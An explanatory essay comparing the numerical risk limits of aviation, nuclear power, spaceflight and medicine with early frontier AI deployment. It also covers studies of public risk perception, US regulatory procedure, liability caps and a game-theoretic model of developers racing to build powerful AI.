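# Risk tolerance in early AI deployment compared with aviation, bridges and medicine

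## How do established engineering fields say how much risk they accept?

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a person, firm or society will accept in return for a benefit. Aviation, bridge building and medicine tolerate little risk. Aviation regulators specify how often a dangerous failure may occur, bridge codes set reliability targets for a structure's working life, and medicines agencies require evidence from trials before a company may sell a drug. These rules came after decades of accidents. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) release their products without closely comparable rules. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) found that developers of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Developers that had set thresholds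 used capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they promise extra safeguards.

People disagree about whether AI should meet the standards of older fields, and the disagreement is hard to follow when they quote those standards loosely. "One in a billion" and "one in 270" are both risks that established fields accept, but neither figure means much unless the reader knows what the field is counting and who would be hurt.

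### Risk, and who bears it

In safety engineering, risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, take this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many international product-safety standards are based. Corporate risk managers often use the broader definition in ISO 31000, where risk is any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prefer the narrower definition when the main aim is to protect human life, and all the limits below use it. Benefits are considered later, when someone has to choose how much risk is acceptable.

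A risk threshold, which is a stated limit on the probability of a given harm, is one of several ways to express risk tolerance. Koessler and colleagues also list rules that require the best available technology, rules that require the consent of the people exposed, and rules that require an operator to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, regardless of the resulting probability.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear station told it to publish tolerable levels of risk. The document, revised in 1992, distinguishes between "accept" and "tolerate", which people often use interchangeably. Accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it stands. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of a benefit,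 trust that someone is controlling it properly, and keep reducing it where possible.

Individual risk is the chance that one particular person comes to harm, usually over a year. Societal risk is the risk of accidents that harm many people at once. Suppose a plant exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in a million chance of death per year. If the deaths come singly, the neighbourhood should expect one per century. If they can only come together, the plant has a 1 in a million chance each year of killing all 10,000, and will most likely kill nobody for many thousands of years. Each neighbour's individual risk is the same in both cases, but few people would consider the plants equally safe. The industrial risk consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues report in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that practitioners often confuse individual risk with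 societal risk, and the risk from one accident scenario with the risk from a whole site.

### The main limits and their units

Each field states its risk limits as harm per unit of exposure, and chooses a unit that suits its work. Aviation uses flight hours. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft manufacturers, each "catastrophic failure condition" should have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. Such a condition would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane, and the category normally includes anything that would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

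The limit applies to each such condition separately, and an airliner has many. The FAA traces this limit to the British regulators who certified Concorde. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, so they set the limit for all systems together at 1 in 10 million flight hours. Checking that total directly proved impractical, so they assumed there were no more than 100 catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share, which is one in a billion.

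For space launches the natural unit is the launch. Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, a compilation of limits from many fields, gives the US rules as 1 in 10,000 per launch for the public overall and 1 in a million for the most exposed member of the public. Launch staff may bear more, about 1 in 5,000 overall and 1 in 100,000 for the most exposed worker. For crewed missions, MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* gives NASA's limit as a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that opposes the building of superintelligent AI; the essay's author used to assess risks for ExxonMobil.)

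| Field | Harm | Limit | Counted per | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner systems, US | Any one failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | On the order of 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Flight hour | FAA |
| Nuclear power, UK (upper line) | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 | Plant-year | Koessler and colleagues |
| Nuclear power, UK (lower line) | Death of a member of the public | Broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 | Plant-year | Koessler and colleagues |
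| Space launch, US | Harm to the public overall | 1 in 10,000 | Launch | Zamalloa-Chion |
| Space launch, US | Harm to the most exposed member of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 | Launch | Zamalloa-Chion |
| Crewed spaceflight, NASA | Death of the crew | 1 in 270 | Mission | MIRI |
| Medicine | Depends on the treatment | No single number | Patient | |

Some of these figures are closer than their different units make them look. A passenger who flies 100 hours a year on aircraft that use the whole allowance for system failures, 1 in 10 million per hour, would face a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100,000 if every such failure were fatal. That risk falls between the two British nuclear lines. The launch limits apply to each launch separately, so a site that launched 100 rockets a year, with the same neighbour most exposed each time, could expose that neighbour to a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000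 and still comply.

For scale, HSE put the yearly chance of death at 1 in 100 for someone who climbs rocks alone for five hours every weekend, 1 in a million for a gas fire or explosion at home, and 1 in 10 million for lightning. The MIRI essay puts an average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash at very roughly 1 in 10,000, the same as the upper nuclear line. HSE also observed that people accept much less risk when others impose it than when they choose it, so two risks with the same odds may not be equally tolerable.

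### Between the two nuclear lines

Unlike the other rules in the table, the British nuclear rules set two limits on risk. The regulator should refuse any risk above the upper limit, and it asks for no further precaution below the lower one. In the wide band between them, a plant may run only if its operator has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

HSE recounts that in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was "reasonably practicable" to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The court held that one must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it. An operator may decline a further precaution only when the money, time or trouble it would take is, in the words of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), "grossly disproportionate" to the risk it would avert. An operator can therefore break the law by ignoring a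 cheap improvement, even if the plant's risk is well below the upper limit. A threshold alone would require nothing more once a design met it.

The upper limit on risk is less strict than the word "unacceptable" suggests. Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles*, a consultancy's account of an earlier revision of the nuclear rules, explains that the regulator renamed its "basic safety limits" as "basic safety levels" and allowed an operator to exceed them with an extremely robust argument that the risk was as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Operators still had to meet legal limits, such as those on radiation dose.

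These lines may also change soon. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) criticised regulators' culture as overly conservative and recommended that the government define the national standard for tolerable risk. The government backed all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026). ONR has since consulted on new principles, partly in response, and the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final version. The numbers in the table come from the 2020 revision. The accepted level of risk is still a political choice, even in a field this old, and the current pressure in Britain is against excessive caution.

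Medicine has no general threshold. Regulators weigh each treatment's benefits against its harms for the patients who would take it, so a cancer drug may cause severe side effects at a rate that would keep a headache tablet off the market. Some specific risks do have numerical limits. Zamalloa-Chion lists an international guideline that holds the extra lifetime cancer risk from certain impurities in medicines to about 1 in 100,000. A fixed limit makes sense here because an impurity has no benefit to weigh against its risk.

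### Limit, record and procedure

People who compare fields often confuse the written risk limit, the field's actual safety record, and the procedure a company uses to show that it complies.

In spaceflight, the accepted risk limit is lower than the historical failure rate. The limit of 1 in 270 is about 0.4%, while the MIRI essay puts the actual failure rate of crewed launches closer to 1%, nearly three times as high. This comparison is rough because the limit applies to an upcoming mission and the failure rate combines past launches.

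In aviation, the figure of one in a billion applies to failures of aircraft systems, not to the overall chance of a crash. The FAA warns that its probability values are not accident-rate goals or expectations. Other rules cover hazards such as an engine rotor bursting its casing. The values also do not include a probability for mistakes by pilots or mechanics, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate one. The Concorde regulators estimated that nine in ten severe accidents came from causes other than system failures.

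An aircraft manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail and grades each failure condition by its worst effects. The grade sets the maximum probability allowed per flight hour: about 1 in 100,000 for a "major" condition, 1 in 10 million for a "hazardous" one and 1 in a billion for a "catastrophic" one. For the more serious conditions, engineers then estimate the probability from the failure rates of the parts, checking whether failures that look independent might share a cause. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and it will not accept a calculated probability of 1 in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

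Nuclear operators do something similar in a safety case. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the draft now under revision, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an installation is safe at each stage of its life. EDF Energy, for example, calculated the individual and societal risk from a proposed reactor design and compared the results with the regulator's targets. The quality of such a calculation depends on how well it models what can go wrong. ONR notes that producing a safety case does not by itself make an installation safe, and the taskforce wanted safety cases to stop being "a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

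Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine estimated probabilities with fixed requirements that apply regardless of those estimates.

### What testing can prove

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and one trial has no influence on the next. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below *p* needs a clean run so long that a system with failure rate *p* would manage it no more than 5% of the time:

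(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *n* must be about 3/*p*.

Testing alone can show that a moderate risk is below a given limit. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, researchers can be 95% confident that the reaction rate is below 1 in 1,000. A reaction that affects 1 patient in 10,000 would still go undetected in about three out of four such trials. To show with the same confidence, by flying alone, that a spacecraft meets NASA's limit of a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew, the agency would need about 810 consecutive missions without losing a crew, which is already infeasible.

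For a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, the rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure. A single aircraft would have to run continuously for about 340,000 years. A thousand test aircraft would need about 340 years, provided that nobody changed the design in that time and the test conditions matched real service. One failure would raise the requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion.

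Experience in service provides more evidence, but only after years of carrying passengers. A thousand airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year log 3 million hours annually. After ten years without a catastrophic system failure, their record would support the Concorde regulators' limit of 1 in 10 million per hour for all systems combined. The same fleet would need a thousand years to support the limit for any one failure condition.

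The sums also hold only if testers know what to test. The FAA concedes that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, because engineers cannot determine all the states a system might enter, or impractical, because of the number of tests. Testing alone therefore cannot show that a system meets a limit of one in a billion, so aviation also relies on design rules, analysis and control over how engineers develop the system.

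## Are new technologies held to a lower safety standard than old ones?

The evidence only partly supports the idea that society gives new technologies more leeway than old ones. Early cars, aircraft and AI models all went into use before anyone had set risk limits for them. But when researchers ask people directly, newness seems, if anything, to make a hazard less acceptable. American regulators have been inconsistent, keeping some new products off the market for years and leaving others almost alone.

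Researchers study the public's attitude to risk in two ways, which often give different results. Revealed tolerance is the risk people appear to accept, judged from what they use, buy or permit. Stated tolerance is the risk they say they would accept when asked.

### Tolerance inferred from accident records

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how safe is safe enough without asking people. As Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, he assumed that society had already found, by trial and error, a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity. If he was right, plotting accident records against economic data shows how much risk people accept for a given benefit.

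Starr reported two patterns. Accepted risk *R* appeared to rise with about the third power of benefit *B*:

*R* ∝ *B*³

An activity with twice the benefit could therefore carry eight times the risk. He also found that, for the same benefit, people accepted roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities such as skiing as from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives.

Starr attached caveats to these numbers that other writers often dropped. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, worried that people had begun to treat the numbers as laws of human behaviour. When Otway and Cohen repeated the analysis on Starr's data, neither pattern held up well.

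The cube rule came partly from miners' wages, which rose with the accident rate. Otway and Cohen objected that most of a miner's wage pays for the work itself, since people in safe jobs earn wages too. When they subtracted $2.00 an hour, their estimate of what coal mining paid for basic services in 1967, the relationship between risk and the remaining pay became essentially linear.

Subtracting the wage for safe work makes a large difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose one miner earns $2.50 an hour and another earns $3.00 for work that is 73% more dangerous. The second miner's wage is only 20% higher, so risk seems to rise with the cube of pay (1.2³ is about 1.73). But if both could earn $2.00 an hour for safe work, the first earns an extra 50 cents for the danger and the second an extra $1.00. The second miner therefore gets twice as much extra pay for 73% more danger, which is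 close to proportional.

Wages depended on more than danger. Larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones, even though the smaller mines had higher accident rates.

Starr's other evidence compared whole activities, but he had very little data. His curve for involuntary risks rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards bring no benefit, so that point's position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen fitted a curve to the other three, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit. For voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8. The two curves cross, so there is no single ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk. The ratio would shrink by a factor of about 18 with each doubling of benefit. Otway and Cohen called any numerical ratio speculative and conceded that so few points did not really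 justify fitting curves, including their own.

The benefits were also hard to measure. Starr valued electric power at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much national income would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen pointed out that the entire output of the electricity, gas and sanitary industries came to only about $100 per person. They did not claim that either figure was correct. But if accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold difference in benefit means a thousandfold difference in accepted risk, which is as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary activities.

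The general direction probably holds. Otway and Cohen still thought people accept more risk when they have some control over it and can avoid it, which fits HSE's observation about imposed risks.

Better data would not solve every problem, because people can live with a risk without agreeing to it. They may not know how large it is, and accident records cannot show what they believed at the time. They may also have no affordable alternative. Starr noticed that more people travelled by car as driving became safer. The risk settled close to the risk of death from disease, and he suggested that this level reflected a real social judgement. Otway and Cohen replied that real disposable income per person grew about fourfold while participation in car travel grew about sevenfold. More people may have driven simply because more people could afford a car.

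Starr's method is particularly unsuited to new technologies. Even if society reaches a sensible balance by trial and error, that takes time. People's use of a product in its first few years is weak evidence that they have accepted its risks, especially if nobody yet knows what those risks are.

### What people say about new hazards

Fischhoff and colleagues doubted Starr's assumptions, so they tried a questionnaire in 1978. Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and said how much risk they would accept from each. In related studies, students, experts and members of the Active Club, a business people's club, answered similar questions.

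*Rating the Risks* reports that participants ranked the 30 items by risk, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so an item scored 200 was judged 20 times as risky as the lowest. They also rated each item on nine characteristics, such as whether people faced the risk voluntarily, whether they could control it, and how familiar it was.

People generally thought that existing risks were too high. This is hard to reconcile with Starr's view that society had found the right balance, because if it had, fewer people should want a different one. But stated tolerance also has a weakness, because people can ask for less risk on a questionnaire without having to pay for it. The same people might answer differently if a safer flight cost them another $200.

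Starr's link between risk and benefit received somewhat more support. Participants saw little relationship between the current risks and benefits of the 30 items, but they were willing to accept higher risks from activities they considered more beneficial. Starr had concentrated on whether a risk was voluntary, but Slovic and colleagues report that familiarity, control, fairness, knowledge of the risk and its potential for catastrophe also seemed to affect what people would accept.

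Many of these characteristics went together. People who considered a risk voluntary, for instance, also tended to consider it controllable and well known. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying scales behind many correlated ratings, showed that two scales captured most of the pattern. One was "dread", which covers how frightening, deadly and potentially catastrophic a hazard seems. The other was "unknown", which covers how poorly people think the risk is understood and includes how new it is.

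Dread was the better predictor of what laypeople wanted from regulators. The more they dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was, the more they wanted the risk reduced, and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. On this evidence, people do not accept a lower safety standard for a technology because it is new. They may demand little regulation of new products they do not dread, but the same is largely true of old ones.

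Nuclear power is the clearest case of a fairly new technology that people dreaded. In *Rating the Risks*, it scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic, while participants considered X-rays, which also involve radiation, more familiar, more voluntary and less frightening. League members and students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of all 30 items. The Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts considered it much less risky than any lay group did.

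Experts and laypeople disagreed partly because they used different measures of risk. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year. Laypeople also considered how many people might die in a disastrous year. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2 million to 1 against it happening in the coming year.

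Both ways of judging risk have a problem when the technology is new. Experts who go by annual deaths will give a low rating to almost anything that has not had time to kill many people, while laypeople who imagine the worst possible year have no record to check their guess against.

Accidents in a poorly understood technology may also matter more to the public than their death toll suggests. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor caused no immediate deaths, and experts expected few or no later cancer deaths, yet it badly damaged the American nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggested that such an accident frightens people because it may signal future trouble. A bus crash that kills 20 people usually changes little, because the risk is already familiar. If this is right, the public is less forgiving of accidents in new technologies than in old ones.

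The two factors describe group averages, and individuals differ a good deal. Slovic and colleagues cite another study in which people fell into four types: some attended mainly to benefits, some mainly to risks, some saw high benefits and high risks together, and some saw anything beneficial as safe. They concluded that there was "no universal cognitive map" of risk. Critics also complained that the questionnaires ignored the social processes that decide which risks a society fears, or that disputes about risk are really about who gets to make decisions and who bears the hazards. Slovic's practical answer, in *Perception of risk* (1987), was that officials who do not understand how people think about risk may write well-intended policies that do not work.

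### Cars, AI and getting used to risk

People can become more tolerant of a technology's risks as it grows familiar, and the car is probably the best example. Historical work by Vardi and by Norton describes how early car deaths provoked public outrage, which later gave way to acceptance. Cars had no grace period as a new technology, since people objected most when they were new.

People accepted cars even though they considered them risky. In *Rating the Risks*, all three lay groups rated motor vehicles as highly risky but gave low risk ratings to vaccinations and home appliances. By then, many Americans would have found it hard to get to work without a car.

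The original questionnaires predate modern AI, so placing AI on the same two scales involves some guesswork. It probably scores high on "unknown" because the technology is new, some of its possible harms are delayed, and its developers cannot fully explain why a model behaves as it does. Its score for dread should depend on the use. A chatbot that gives bad cooking advice is not very frightening, but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or that escapes its developer's control, has most of the characteristics that put nuclear power at the extreme end of the scale. A single average score for AI would hide that difference, just as a single score for radiation would hide the difference between X-rays and reactors.

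Perceived benefit matters too, as it did in the older studies. Brauner and colleagues (2025) found that it influenced people's judgements of AI more than perceived risk did. That could explain why some people use AI despite worrying about it, but it does not show that they are content with the risk.

Australian polling suggests that many people are not content with the risks of AI. In the Lowy Institute's polls, the share of Australians who thought those risks outweighed the benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, while use of AI also rose. Someone who applied Starr's method to the usage figures would conclude that tolerance had grown. The polls don't measure how much risk people would accept, so they can't establish that tolerance fell, but they do suggest that rising use is poor evidence of consent.

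### Why the law can be strict or lenient

Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, argued that American law was much harder on new risks than on old ones, and traced the difference to two regulatory procedures. Under standard-setting, a company may operate as it likes until an agency issues a rule requiring it to do better, whereas under screening it needs a licence before it can start.

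Congress generally chose standards for existing hazards and screening for new ones. Regulators set standards for cars and coal burning but screened aircraft and nuclear plants. A product's age could also determine how it was treated within a single agency. The Food and Drug Administration left natural foods largely alone, required approval for new additives, and had a separate category for substances that scientists had considered safe when the agency consulted them in the late 1950s.

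The choice of procedure decides whether a manufacturer must prove that a product is safe before release or a regulator must prove that it is dangerous before stopping it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets standards, had been moving towards a policy of making employers prove that exposure to carcinogens was safe. In a 1980 case on workplace limits for benzene, the Supreme Court held that OSHA itself had to show a "significant risk". The FDA, by contrast, could refuse a new food additive if the manufacturer had not proved it safe.

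Many products fall between clearly safe and clearly dangerous. Huber pointed out that screening keeps such products off the market, while standard-setting lets them stay. If two chemicals have the same risk and the same quality of evidence, one could therefore stay on sale while the other is kept out, because the first reached the market earlier.

Screening also makes the company pay for the evidence. If the tests for a new pesticide cost $20 million and the manufacturer expects to earn $19 million from it, the manufacturer won't submit it to the regulator, even if it is safe. Delay hurts a company seeking approval, whereas a company facing a new standard saves money for as long as it can keep the agency in court.

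Old industries had another advantage, since laws on standards usually limited the costs that an agency could impose and screening laws rarely did. OSHA's standards, for example, had to be "feasible", which the Supreme Court took to mean, in a 1981 case about cotton dust, that they must not threaten the industry as a whole. The Court approved a standard under which, by OSHA's estimate, 15% of textile workers would still develop byssinosis, a lung disease.

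Huber's explanation for the double standard was political. Workers, owners and customers will fight to keep a product they already have, but when a regulator blocks a new one, the people who would have benefited usually do not know what they have lost. He doubted that ignorance about new hazards was the main reason, because experts were also badly informed about old hazards such as asbestos and wood fires.

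Huber's main objection was that strictness towards new products can make people less safe. New products often replace old ones, and the law often prevented regulators from comparing the two. The FDA banned plastic drinks bottles made of acrylonitrile because small amounts of a carcinogen leached into the drink. It had no power to consider whether the plastic bottles were safer than glass ones, which Huber said had exploded and caused tens of thousands of injuries a year.

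The examples are persuasive as far as they go, but Huber chose them to support a case against this kind of regulation. He also claimed that new products are almost uniformly safer than those they replace, and a handful of examples cannot support so broad a claim. Besides being new, most of his new products needed approval under a law Congress had already passed.

In *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), Wansley examined technologies without such a gatekeeper and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He asked why the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not regulated fracking, the FDA had not regulated e-cigarettes, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had not regulated autonomous vehicles. He concluded that agencies predictably fail to act while action is still politically easy.

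To issue a rule, an American agency must publish a proposal, invite comments and give a reasoned response to the important ones. Companies can slow the process by flooding the agency with comments. The agency must also estimate the costs and benefits of major rules, and a court may strike down a rule as arbitrary if the agency cannot justify it. All of this requires information that hardly exists when a technology is new. An agency that expects to lose in court may reasonably decide to wait for better evidence.

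Meanwhile, new companies hire lobbyists, form a trade association and employ more people. By the time the agency has its evidence, they may be strong enough to block the rule. Wansley calls this interest group entrenchment. He also describes social norm entrenchment, in which the public becomes so attached to a product that restrictions would fail even without lobbying. His example is the mobile phone. The United States had about 5 million wireless subscribers in 1990, and he thinks the government could probably have restricted phones then if they had caused cancer. (He notes there is no evidence they do.) A generation later, it would have been much harder. The same mechanism may help explain why Americans stopped objecting to cars.

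Wansley admits that he cannot prove his claims in the abstract and relies on case studies. Scholars disagree about whether rulemaking has become as slow as its critics believe. One of Wansley's cases, e-cigarettes, changed later in 2016, when the FDA extended its tobacco rules to them. This shows that an agency can act after an industry has grown, but not whether it would have chosen a stricter rule earlier.

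Huber and Wansley seem to disagree about whether the law is hard on new technologies, but they are mostly describing different legal starting points.

| New product | Federal position when the author wrote | Who had to produce the evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food additive | Needed FDA approval | Manufacturer | Huber |
| Pesticide | Needed an EPA licence | Manufacturer | Huber |
| Aircraft | Needed FAA approval | Manufacturer | Huber |
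| Nuclear plant | Needed a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Operator | Huber |
| Fracking | EPA had not regulated it | Agency | Wansley |
| E-cigarettes | FDA had not regulated them | Agency | Wansley |
| Autonomous vehicles | NHTSA had not regulated them | Agency | Wansley |

A product covered by an existing licensing system stays off the market until regulators approve it, while a product outside any such system can spread unless they intervene. Regulators know little about the new risk in both cases, but their lack of knowledge makes it harder for the applicant to get approval in the first case and harder for the agency to justify restrictions in the second.

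Huber's contrast between cars and aircraft helps explain the treatment of autonomous vehicles. A company with a new airliner must satisfy the FAA before it carries passengers. Federal law had never required such approval for cars, so a company with a new self-driving system could start from the permissive rules for ordinary vehicles, even though the two technologies might be equally new and equally hard to assess. Treatment has also differed among products within the FDA's remit. By Huber's account, the agency spent ten years on the sweetener aspartame, while e-cigarettes reached the market without its approval.

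Technologies outside any regulatory scheme face something like the older system that Huber describes, in which courts dealt with risks only after someone had been hurt. The injured person had to prove harm and its cause, which was often impossible. Huber saw an advantage in waiting for an injury, because the court could judge actual harm and by then knew what the product was good for. The disadvantage is that the court acts only after the first injury, which could be very large.

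General-purpose AI arrived on the lenient side of this divide. No US agency licensed AI models before release, so developers did not have to prove that their models were safe. A regulator who wanted to stop them would have needed evidence of harm, and there was very little. AI systems inside aircraft or medical devices are an exception, because regulators already license those products. The period when regulation would be easy, according to Wansley's argument, may also have been unusually short for AI, because he had in mind start-ups with no lobbyists, while Google and Meta were among the world's largest companies before they released their first chatbots.

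His other mechanism, public attachment to the technology, is less visible so far. If people had become attached to AI as they did to mobile phones, acceptance would probably have grown with use, but in Australia worry has grown instead.

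## Why do developers run more risk with a new technology?

Lenient law lets a company take risks, but the company also needs a reason to take them. The reasons developers usually give are the benefits of their products and what they learn by releasing them. They also face pressures that would push them towards risk even if they learned nothing from early release, and several of these pressures are stronger while a technology is young.

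### Harm the company cannot pay for

A company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth. Suppose an AI developer worth $10 billion releases a model that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, five times the value of the company. The owners' expected loss is only $100 million, because at worst they lose their $10 billion and other people bear the rest.

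Now suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of disaster and cost $1 billion. Society should want it, because it would reduce expected damage by $25 billion. But the owners' expected loss would fall by only $50 million, so buying it would leave them $950 million worse off. In general, when the damage *L* exceeds the company's assets *A*, reducing the probability of disaster by Δ*p* is worth Δ*p* × *L* to society but only Δ*p* × *A* to the owners. In this example, the owners receive one five-hundredth of the benefit. If the damage were $5 billion, the company could pay for all of it, and a court that made it do so would give the owners the right incentive.

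A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has less reason to prevent that harm. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Compulsory insurance can reduce it, since an insurer will charge a careless company more. But insurers set prices from accident records, and a new technology has almost no record.

The harms that AI developers plan for could be too large for them to compensate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on its most dangerous models, counts a harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with nuclear power because an accident in either industry could cause more harm than the whole industry could compensate.

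The largest AI developers are worth far more than $10 billion, so for them the incentive fails only at larger harms. Their owners may also care about damage they will never pay for, especially if they would be among the victims. The example shows what an owner who cared only about money would do, but it doesn't show that a real developer has skipped a safeguard for this reason.

Ordinary negligence law still gives developers some reason to be careful. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. An AI developer may therefore be unable to defend itself by showing that its rivals are just as careless, although plaintiffs cannot collect more than the developer has.

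### Laws that shelter a young industry

Governments have sometimes reduced a new industry's liability on purpose. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 capped what an airline owed for the death of a passenger on an international flight at 125,000 gold francs, later worth about $8,300. In return, the passenger's family did not have to prove negligence, because the airline had to pay unless it proved it had taken all necessary measures to prevent the harm. The cap did not protect an airline guilty of wilful misconduct.

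The US Congress did something similar for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to Kierans and colleagues, the act caps liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. They note that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but doesn't limit the harm itself. They still think the act is a useful precedent, because offering to cap AI developers' liability might persuade them to accept strict safety standards. Nuclear operators had to accept a lot in exchange for the cap, since they still needed a licence to run a plant.

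Congress sheltered commercial spaceflight from regulation rather than from lawsuits. In 2004 it created a "learning period" during which the FAA may not regulate the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft, except in response to deaths, serious injuries or events that could have caused them. Congress set the period to end in 2012 but has repeatedly extended it. Operators must still tell passengers about the risks and get their written consent, and must follow the launch limits that protect people on the ground.

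AI has no general liability cap in the United States, but some politicians have tried to shield it from state regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department set up a task force to do so in January 2026. Supporters argued that differing state rules would slow American companies down in their competition with China.

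The House's ban would have been unusually generous to AI developers. In spaceflight, passengers have agreed to the danger and bystanders keep their protection, whereas the ban would have stopped states from protecting bystanders when no federal licensing system for AI existed to take over. It failed in Congress, and states went on legislating. The developer Anthropic (2026) notes in a post on its safety policy that California and New York have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

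The additional risk these shelters cause is hard to estimate, because an airline with capped liability can still lose its aircraft and customers after a crash. But the shelters show that lawmakers sometimes knowingly move part of a new industry's risk onto other people, at least for a time.

### The racing model

Competition can make developers careless even when a disaster would hurt them as much as anyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed this with a simple model in which teams race to build the first powerful AI.

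Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning total safety. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team does not mind who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

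In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same level of safety and one of them cuts its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

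*s* = μ/(*en*)

If μ is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*).

More rivals make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI less safe. The speed it gains from cutting safety is still worth as much as before. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams run no risk, but five teams have a 60% chance of disaster. If the five teams were half as hostile (*e* = 0.5), the chance would fall to 20%.

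The teams' knowledge also matters. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2 and *e* = 1:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Adding teams can reduce risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners. If capability matters much more than corner-cutting (μ = 10), a weak team is unlikely to beat one rival and even less likely to beat four, so going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from about 1.3% to 0.5%.

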